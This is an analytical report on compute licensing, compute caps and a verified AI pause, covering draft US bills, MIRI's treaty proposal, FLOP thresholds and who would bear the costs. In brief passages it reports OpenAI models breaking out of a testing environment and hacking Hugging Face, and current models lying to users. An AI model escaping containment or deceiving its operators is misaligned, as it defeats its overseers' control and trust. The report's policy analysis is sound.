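# The political feasibility of compute licensing, compute caps and a verified AI pause

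## What licences, caps and pauses would require

Compute licensing, compute caps and a verified pause are three proposed ways for governments to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware used to build it. "Compute" means computing power, which AI companies get mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Under a licensing rule, a company would need government permission to run a large cluster of these chips, start a large training run or release the resulting model. A cap would set a limit on computation that no company could exceed, even with a licence. A verified pause would stop work on the most capable systems, under an agreement that let each government check that the others had stopped.

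Versions of compute licences, caps and pauses now exist as draft law or as a draft treaty, but as of early October 2026 Congress had enacted none of them. Whether it could, and whether China and the chip-making countries would agree, depends on who would lose from each rule, how much power they have to block it, and what might win their consent. It also depends on how the rules are drafted. The computing thresholds in the main texts differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a politician who backs "a limit on compute" may mean a rule for a handful of companies or for thousands of laboratories.

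### Why the hardware

An AI model has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a machine learns from the data) and compute, which chips supply. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing and send it anywhere. Chips are harder to move secretly, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute would be the easiest ingredient to regulate. First, outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Second, chips are physical objects, so a government can stop a buyer from getting them. Third, inspectors can count chips and measure how much work they do. Fourth, very few firms control the hardest steps of production, which are designing the chips, making the extreme-ultraviolet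 lithography machines that print their circuits, and fabricating the chips.

A regulator could do all this once a law gave it the power, but controlling hardware might not be enough. Sastry and colleagues noted that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and that every restriction gives people a reason to get around it. They also worried about privacy, commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

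Legislators can limit either the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP, or the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second, measured in FLOPS. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, observe that regulatory proposals use both, with figures such as 10^25 FLOP for a run (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster. An inspector can check a limit on speed by visiting the building before anyone trains anything in it, whereas enforcing a limit on the total requires either trustworthy records or monitoring while the chips run.

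### From reporting duties to a pause

The mildest rule, and the baseline for comparing stricter ones, is a reporting duty. It requires a developer or cloud provider to notify a government agency of large training runs or large clusters, but leaves both free to proceed.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would go a step further and make testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a developer broadly, as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, including by taking steps to start the training run. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data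 and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which are in effect the model). A developer that refused could not release the system outside the company, whether for sale or as a free download, and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The program would offer classified tests for loss of human control, usefulness to foreign adversaries as a weapon, and attempts by a system to deceive its operators, and would give each developer a formal report on the results.

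S. 2938 doesn't require a model to pass its tests, so a developer that took part, handed over its weights and did badly in every test could still put the model on sale. This makes the bill closer to reporting than to licensing, despite its severe fines. Its sponsors postponed the harder decision about permanent oversight. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for it, with recommendations on licensing requirements and on automated monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also draw up options for preventing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

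Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes two bipartisan House bills that propose related controls. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

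The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, a temporary pause on "advanced" systems and, after the pause, licensing proper. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either outperforms humans in most domains or tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Advanced systems are those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department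 of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

The charter would work as a licence. Companies would submit plans before development and wait for final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News reports that regulators would have full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, and that a company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors modelled on the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils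 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The bill's pause has no end date. It lasts until the government has built and staffed a new department, so a president or Congress hostile to that department could prolong the pause by neglecting the department. An industry that would normally be content with an understaffed regulator would therefore have a strong reason to want this one's posts filled. The bill also bans what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These are tests of behaviour, and the press accounts give no FLOP threshold for them. Researchers have already documented current models lying to their users, so the clause, read literally, could reach products now on sale. That is hard to reconcile with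 Casar's assurance that nobody is coming to take away ChatGPT.

The definition of superintelligence has shifted too. In the one-page summary that accompanied the first announcement, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system that could "match or exceed" human capabilities across "a broad range" of tasks. The version that reporters described three weeks later covers only systems that exceed humans in most domains. The earlier wording would have covered far more systems, and a court might have ruled that it applied to some existing ones.

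Unlike a licensing rule, a cap applies however well a company behaves. Lawmakers can cap the operations in a training run, the number of chips or amount of electric power that one owner may assemble, or the output of chip factories. A moratorium on new data centers, such as the one Sanders proposed in the U.S. Congress in March 2026, limits compute indirectly. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is from the campaign group PauseAI, would build the cap into hardware, with chips that are designed to stay within a set number of operations or to stop working without a periodically renewed licence. They would back this with a chip registry and production quotas. They concede that some of these mechanisms, above all the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

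The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a different kind of cap, on how companies divide the compute they already own. Its stated aim is pacing, which means controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence, a milder goal than stopping them for good. The group's earlier *AI 2040: Plan A* proposed an international effort to pace the frontier as part of a broader package of policies, with countries coordinating before any serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that it may be better to start domestically and expand from there. It describes its four domestic options as tentative, the product of "the better part of a week".

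The simplest of the four is a temporary halt to any improvement in frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute for customer inference, which means running finished models for customers rather than training new ones. Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap. A longer-lasting rule would reserve minimum shares of each company's compute, for example 70% for inference for outside customers and 25% for "transparent safety" work, with third-party auditors inside the companies to check the split. For the 25%, the auditors would check only that the company published the code and results, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research, which companies and critics would dispute endlessly. A company could in principle use this share to make its models more capable,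 but its rivals would benefit from the published work.

In the example, a company has 5% of its compute left for work it wants to keep private. An owner of 100,000 H100 chips would have 5,000 for private use, and an owner of a million would have 50,000. A rule based on shares therefore slows every company and preserves the ranking among them, whereas a fixed ceiling in FLOP constrains the largest companies first. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities while the rule is in force and adjust the shares accordingly.

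As an alternative to shares, they suggest limiting the use of AI to speed up AI research. For that work, companies could use only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The option they consider best in principle, but hardest to run, is a cap on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the law would set a maximum, for example "less than 1% existential risk per month". A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would accumulate a risk of about 11%, which suggests that the number would be hard to defend in a congressional hearing. Such estimates are subjective, and the group admits that the scheme would be more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government.

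A verified pause is the strictest of these proposals, and the most complete draft of one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined performance of 16 Nvidia H100s) outside a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025.

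Verification takes up much of the plan because neither leading party would trust the other's word. Governments would first find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence services and inspections at short notice. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors with continuing physical access to monitored sites would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones, until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of this checking on the chip. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, arguing that better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on compute. They would police this partly through interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the skills to do such research. Enforcement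 of the halt, which could last decades, would start with diplomacy and sanctions and extend to unspecified action to "disrupt" a forbidden project.

They acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. An appendix therefore sets out a staged version, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full treaty.

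The order from reporting to pause is only a rough guide to strictness, since a licence that no applicant can obtain amounts to a ban, and a cap far above anyone's plans changes nothing. The Sanders–Casar bill would start with a domestic pause, stricter than many caps, and later relax it into licensing. Regulators could inspect American companies, but the pause would not be verified in the sense used here, because the bill would bind no other country and only directs the government to seek agreements abroad.

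### What each threshold would catch

An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Real training runs lose more than half of that while chips wait for data and for one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable working figure. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Sixteen H100s would take close to five years to perform 10^24.

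| Threshold in FLOP | Rule that uses it | Time for 100,000 H100s | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI agreement: approval and monitoring | 4 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 | MIRI agreement: prohibition | 7 hours | 5 years |
| 10^25 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause, then charter | 3 days | 50 years |
| 10^26 | S. 2938: compulsory testing | 29 days | 500 years |

The limit is 16 chips because an owner who stayed just inside it and cheated without interruption would need five years to finish one forbidden run. That owner would be at risk of being caught many times before finishing in the early 2030s. But a limit this low would also cover a university department or small company with 17 H100s, whereas Sastry and colleagues advised confining regulation to industrial-scale computing.

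Published estimates of training compute show which well-known models each bill would cover. Most of these estimates come from outsiders, because companies seldom disclose the figure. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. S. 2938 would therefore cover Grok 4, which is about five times over its threshold, but not GPT-4, which is at about a fifth of it. The Sanders–Casar threshold covers both, so it classes as "advanced" a model that was already three and a half years old when the bill appeared. The pause would therefore apply to the frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet achieved, and to any developer within a few years of them.

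The MIRI ceiling is far lower. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so no one could lawfully train either of them again. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about 29 days. Those chips cost roughly $31 million, based on the price the MIRI team gives for sixteen. Many organisations that could never compete with OpenAI could raise that sum, and the agreement would give each of them something to lose.

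### Adoption and survival

A compute licensing rule, compute cap or verified pause is politically feasible if it can be adopted and then survive. It is adopted when a legislature enacts it, or governments sign and ratify it, with its main duties still in the text. It survives if it continues to bind the companies and countries it covers through elections, lawsuits, budget fights and changes in the technology. It can fail to survive because it is repealed, or because its agency loses funding, its exemptions widen or its numerical limits go out of date while it is still law.

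Compute thresholds go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would in a little over four years produce what takes 10^26 today. Chips also get cheaper, so more organisations can afford a run of any given size. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year, while the models below it become more dangerous. Both effects are bad for a law that needs political support. Someone has to be able to change the threshold, and legislation differs on who. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission update its thresholds without a vote of the full Parliament, as Al Ramiah and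 colleagues point out. This makes the European thresholds easier to keep current, but also easier to weaken without attracting attention.

Political scientists explain why rules pass or fail partly by whether the interests affected are concentrated or diffuse. An interest is concentrated when a few actors each have a lot at stake, and diffuse when many actors each have a little at stake. Limits on compute would impose costs on AI developers, chip designers and the hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that own very large cloud data centers), while everyone would get a small share of the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe. Concentrated interests organise more easily because each member has enough at stake to pay for lobbying.

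Opponents also need to win only once, because one actor or a determined minority can stop a rule at any veto point. In the United States, a committee chairman can refuse to schedule a vote, senators can filibuster, the president can veto a bill, and a court can block a law. An agreement on the MIRI model would have to clear the American veto points and then those of every other government whose chips matter.

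A side payment is money, legal protection or some other benefit given to those who would lose from a rule so that they will accept it. One common form is grandfathering, which exempts existing owners or activities from a new rule or gives them free permits. It appeals most to owners who fear a stranded asset, an investment that loses its value because a rule forbids its intended use, such as a data center built for training if training were banned. Even the MIRI text includes a similar concession. It would let existing chips keep running existing models under supervision, although destroying the chips would make cheating much slower. Scher and colleagues describe this choice as a balance between political viability and effectiveness. They also suggest offering reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure.

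A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. One came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Scripps News reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days. In September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the superintelligence ban in a press release that quoted messages the OpenAI agents had sent one another. Neither bill had become law by early October.

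## Who would bear the cost of each regime

AI developers spend much of their income on computing from cloud companies, which in turn spend the money on chips, buildings and electricity. Chip designers then pay factories and memory makers. Investors and lenders advance a large part of the money years before any customer pays. Who loses first from a limit on compute depends on where in this chain it applies. A cap on training runs would affect developers immediately but may have little effect on chip factories for a year or two. If new chips were frozen instead, the factories would lose business at once, while developers could keep selling their existing products.

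### The chain of payments

Anthropic has disclosed more about its finances than any other frontier developer because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion and spent 55% of that on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In the third quarter it took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By then it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

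A limit on compute would not bankrupt Anthropic immediately. At the end of September it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and only $70 billion of its commitments were due within twelve months. It can pay the rest only if its revenue keeps growing or investors still expect it to. The final cost of some agreements depends on how much capacity the supplier delivers, so a freeze on construction would reduce what Anthropic owes. Under a cap on training, the chips would still be delivered and Anthropic would still owe the rent on them.

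Anthropic rents some of its computing power from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists payments of at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, under terms that run into 2029. SpaceXAI trains the Grok models, so if a rule ruined Anthropic, a rival would lose one of its best customers.

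The hyperscalers invest before they receive the rental income. In late October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest $720–740 billion of capital that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Amazon's share was about $220 billion, Alphabet's $195–205 billion, Microsoft's $170 billion and Meta's $135–145 billion. Not all of this is for AI (Amazon's figure includes warehouses), but AI explains most of the increase. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars of spending is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the market.

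A large part of that investment becomes revenue for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Its data center sales were $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the October total, and smaller cloud companies and other businesses for the rest. Nvidia owns no chip factories and has promised its suppliers, including the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Most of the latest increase is for memory. A treaty would need the consent of governments that take pride in several of these suppliers.

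Power companies would keep selling electricity to existing data centers under any rule that let those centers run models, but they would lose the growth they expect from new ones. On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won control of Congress, Vistra's shares fell 9% and Constellation Energy's fell 5%, according to CNA's *AI data-center stocks slide, renewables rally after Democratic US midterm sweep*. Both companies generate power and have a large stake in Texan data center projects. Shares in GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, fell 5.8%.

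Construction workers depend on the next project, since their job at a site ends when it opens. The building trades unions therefore have much more to fear from a freeze on new data centers than from a cap on training runs, which would reduce orders gradually. Their members could find other work, at least in the economy of late 2026. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that construction other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Housebuilders could hire workers who lost their jobs to a freeze, though perhaps at lower pay and in another state. Buyers of ordinary computers would gain too, because the AI boom has pushed up prices that had fallen for decades. These potential winners are many and scattered, and few of them would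 attribute lower computer prices to a chip law.

Counties tax data centers as property, and some states let them tax the servers inside. Under a freeze, counties would keep their existing revenue but lose what they expected from unbuilt sites, which would hurt most where officials have already borrowed against that expected revenue. Where counties tax servers, a chip freeze would also gradually reduce revenue, because servers lose taxable value as they age and their owners could not replace them.

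### Lenders, shareholders and the economy

In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Each of those bonds is backed by a whole company, including its advertising or software business. Lenders to a single building with a single tenant are more exposed. Nvidia has taken on some of that risk by providing $105 billion of credit support for a data center campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will occupy under 20-year leases, Tom's Hardware reports. If a training ban left OpenAI unable to pay for the campus, Nvidia, which sold the chips, could bear some of the loss.

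Shareholdings also link the companies in the supply chain. Amazon and Alphabet's Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the flotation, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Even a supplier that would lose few orders from a training cap would lose money on its shares in the developer. Index funds extend this exposure to ordinary savers, and one analytics firm expected the funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

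Technology companies made up more than 35% of the S&P 500's value on 5 November 2026, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). That figure excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index puts in other sectors. The technology sector had its largest one-day fall in more than six years that week, as investors worried that the new Congress would slow data center building. During trading on 5 November, Nvidia was down 7.5%, AMD 14.6% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 12.1%, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*.

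Those falls are a poor measure of what a compute limit would cost shareholders. AI shares had already been sliding for a month, and disappointing results from Alphabet, Amazon and Intel had deepened the slide just before the election. Analysts also doubted that any new law could seriously stall construction, and two weeks later Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price. Still, the falls suggest that investors expect losses well before a rule takes effect, which gives shareholders a reason to lobby while a bill is still in committee.

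The effect on the whole economy is harder to pin down. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of 2025 US growth that came directly from AI investment range from about zero to 92%. Economists disagree mainly about imports. Computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, and much of it is made in Asia, but gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. Trump and his advisers have used the high estimates to argue against regulation.

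Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports a calculation by analysts at a firm called Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off annualised US growth in the third quarter of 2026. The figure doesn't mean that AI made the economy smaller, because statisticians subtract those imports to offset the same machines they have already counted as investment.

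The research firm Capital Economics takes a middle view, crediting AI investment with about 0.3 percentage points of growth in 2025 and expecting a 10% annual fall in AI spending to cut growth by around 0.1 points, as CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports. If that ratio held for a complete stop, growth would fall by about one point, but nobody has tested it at that scale. The firm's economist Stephen Brown worries more about share prices, because well-off households have been spending their gains. He estimates that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would reduce GDP by 1% compared with its present course. Oxford Economics includes some of this stock market effect when it attributes about a third of recent US growth to AI, according to CNA's *October dive for AI-related shares tests broader US stock market's resilience* (2026).

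A chip freeze might reduce American output by less than its dollar value suggests, because so much of the equipment is imported, but it could still cause a recession through the stock market. With a construction freeze, a larger share of the harm would fall on domestic wages.

### Losses under four designs

The table assumes a licensing rule with a threshold around 10^26 FLOP and a regulator that usually grants licenses. The training cap does not restrict inference, and the freeze lasts a year. The pause follows MIRI's draft treaty, which would let existing models run in monitored buildings.

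| Interest | Licensing | Cap on training runs | Freeze on new chips or data centers | Full pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Little, unless approvals are slow | Some orders | Almost all AI sales under a chip freeze; fewer under a building freeze | Orders for training chips, perhaps for decades |
| Chip factories and memory makers | Little | Some orders | Idle capacity, softened by purchase commitments | Growth they have already built for |
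| Hyperscalers | Paperwork | Value of their stakes in developers | Growth, though they save cash and their existing chips may earn more | Value of training sites and stakes |
| Frontier developers | Time and secrecy; they may gain from fewer rivals | Most of the value of future models | Room to expand | Future models, and control of their own sites |
| Power companies, builders and unions | Little | Later projects | New projects, at once under a building freeze | Most new projects |
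| Local treasuries | Little | Some future revenue | Expected revenue from new sites | Expected revenue, and some existing sites |
| Lenders | Little | Loans to developers | Loans for unfinished sites; loans against existing chips become safer | Loans for training sites and to developers |
| Shareholders | Little | Developers' growth | Chip makers' profits | Losses across the whole sector |
| Open-weight developers | Freedom to publish large models | Little below the cap, and they catch up | Cheap computing | Most models of current size |
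| Start-ups and universities | Little below the threshold | Little | Cheap computing | Private clusters of more than 16 chips |

Anthropic's share price roughly indicates how much of a developer's value depends on models it has yet to build. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting every share it may have to issue, and its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Suppose a training cap froze its models, its revenue stayed at that level, and it kept 30% of revenue as profit because it no longer paid to develop larger models. The 30% is a guess. At 17.9 times expected profit, the S&P 500 average that week according to CNA, the company would be worth about $364 billion, a quarter of the offer price. If revenue doubled before levelling off, it would be worth about half the offer price.

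So a cap could leave every product on sale and improve the company's cash flow, but still destroy hundreds of billions of dollars of shareholders' wealth. Developers see their business as dependent on new models. Anthropic's draft prospectus tied customer usage and revenue to model releases and called for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

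A cap might soon reduce the leading developer's present revenue too. It would prevent rivals from overtaking the leader but let them catch up, and within a year or two several companies may sell models about as good as the leader's. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models. Customers do seem to follow quality. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

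Who bears the cost of a cap also depends on how it treats research computing. The AI Futures Project's simplest option would devote all of a company's chips to serving paying customers. If a developer had been using half of its chips for research, the capacity it could sell would immediately double. Some of the added capacity would relieve shortages, and the rest would lower prices, which would benefit businesses that buy AI services. Chip designers would be affected later. Nvidia says demand exceeds what it can supply, so a moderate drop in orders would shorten its queue before it reduced sales.

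A full pause would impose losses on developers as well as suppliers, and its length matters as much as its terms. Anthropic could pay its bills through a one-year halt. The halt MIRI proposes could last decades, much longer than any chip now in service would last. Under such a halt, owners of data centers built for training would have to find other uses for them or close them. Owners of ordinary cloud sites would stay in business, but with inspectors on site.

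### A one-year freeze on new chips

In one scenario, governments everywhere ban the sale of new data center chips for one year, while gaming chips and other products stay on sale. The scenario assumes that Nvidia would otherwise have sold data center chips at the rate of the quarter to 25 October 2026, and that none of the lost sales would come back later. It also assumes that Nvidia's data center business has the same gross margin as the whole company (74.8%) and that Nvidia could cancel its orders to suppliers without penalty.

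Nvidia would lose four times $107.6 billion, or $430 billion, of revenue. About $108 billion of that would have gone on making the chips, so Nvidia would lose $322 billion of gross profit, before research, administration and tax. Most of the $108 billion would be lost by Nvidia's suppliers, also as revenue rather than profit, and adding it to the $430 billion would count the same money twice. Nvidia's customers would keep the $430 billion they had meant to spend. The hyperscalers would account for $240 billion of that. The customers would have fewer chips than they wanted, but in autumn 2026 several of them were investing more cash than they took in.

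Each assumption biases the estimate in a known direction. The first understates the loss because sales are growing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter and growth of 75% in the financial year after that. Even excluding the first quarter of the current year, that growth rate implies annual data center sales above $550 billion. The calculation also leaves out AMD, Broadcom and the chips Google designs for itself.

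The assumption about cancelling orders is the most doubtful. Nvidia has ordered for growth, committing $203 billion to suppliers for its next financial year, almost twice the production cost in the calculation. If the suppliers held it to those contracts, Nvidia would be paying for memory and factory time it could not use. That would shift some of the loss from the suppliers to Nvidia, so the memory makers and TSMC have some protection against a short freeze. Nvidia would probably lead the campaign against one.

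Some sales would be delayed rather than lost, because customers who can't get enough chips today would still want them when the ban ended. But a factory can't make two years' worth of chips in one year, so Nvidia would never recover the whole amount. A ban in the United States alone would cost Nvidia less, since the company could sell the chips abroad, but the ban would also achieve less.

A freeze would benefit people who already own chips. AI chips normally lose value because better ones arrive, and a freeze would stop that. Demand would keep rising. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. With no new supply, rents would go up. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is in place, so a 20% increase would be worth about $7 billion a year to SpaceXAI. Anthropic's contract protects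 it from an increase into 2029, but a start-up that rents by the month would pay the higher price immediately.

A freeze on new buildings would affect Nvidia less than a chip freeze, because owners could still replace old chips in existing data centers with new ones that do more work with the same electricity. Builders and their unions would lose their next projects, and counties would lose the sites they had hoped for. Alphabet's budget shows how much spending each freeze could stop. About 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers, according to the company, as quoted by Fitzgerald. A chip freeze would stop most of the spending on servers and networking, while a building freeze would stop the spending on data centers and on any equipment left without space.

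### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Licensing looks cheap in the table, but its critics say newcomers would struggle to afford it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate Judiciary panel that the government consider licences for AI models above some threshold of capability. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published within the week by the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, argued that a company with billions of dollars can easily afford compliance costs that would keep newcomers out. It added that a start-up with a better product would have a reason to stay below the size that triggered the rule. It also objected that a government able to withhold licences could punish companies whose chatbots expressed unwelcome opinions.

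The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that an industry with enough political power will generally acquire regulation and shape it for its own benefit, and that control over who may enter is one of the things it wants most. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

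How much a compute licence would burden developers depends largely on its threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the application, audits and lawyers cost $10 million whatever the size of the model, and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At the working speed used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million to rent. The licence would add 7%. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, the run costs $14 million and the licence adds 72%. At 10^24 FLOP, the licence would cost seven times as much as the computing. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, so they exaggerate the burden at every level, but a more careful count would still show the licence adding proportionally more to the cost of smaller runs.

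An added cost of 7% would keep out few companies that could otherwise reach the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it released Grok 4, which was well over the 10^26 threshold. An extra $10 million would have made no difference to it. Americans for Prosperity has a much stronger case at the lower thresholds. Its case also gets stronger over time, because a $10 million licence becomes a larger share of the cost of training as chips get cheaper.

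Delay may be a bigger barrier for start-ups than fees. An established developer can sell its existing models while it waits for the approval that the Sanders–Casar bill would require, whereas a start-up has nothing to sell and pays its staff and rent with investors' money. Any exemption for models already on the market would add to the established developer's advantage.

Stigler also described drawbacks of regulation for the firms that want it, which his followers tend to quote less. Small firms gain influence because they carry more weight in politics than in the market. Public procedures are slow and expensive, and outsiders get a say in how the industry runs. The Sanders–Casar charter would add full access for regulators, prison terms and the possible destruction of a company's technology. An incumbent seems unlikely to design such terms to keep out competitors. Stigler's theory fits a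 light licence with a slow queue for newcomers much better, which is also the version an industry lobby would be most likely to leave in a bill.

Legislators can reduce large developers' advantage by exempting small ones. A high compute threshold roughly does this. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, adds a revenue test and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, a revenue test would also exempt a new laboratory that has billions from investors but no product. The AI Futures Project's scheme of fixed shares has less of this problem, though it preserves developers' ranking by size.

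A chip freeze would protect incumbents better than any of these licences. The companies that owned chips when it began would own nearly all the chips in existence, and a well-funded newcomer could not buy enough to compete. Critics of regulatory moats have focused mostly on licensing, perhaps because Altman called for it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, can't recall a copy once someone has it. Revoking a developer's licence would therefore do little after release, so a cautious regulator would have reason to refuse one in the first place. Publishing the weights would also make it difficult to comply with the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act. Under a training cap, by contrast, open-weight developers below the cap could catch up with companies that charge for access, unless the cap was as low as MIRI's.

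Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models rather than training large models themselves, so a licence or cap on frontier training would affect them mainly through the price and quality of the models they buy. They might benefit if competition among models just under a cap pushed prices down. A chip freeze would hurt most the start-ups that train their own models, since few have long contracts or chips of their own.

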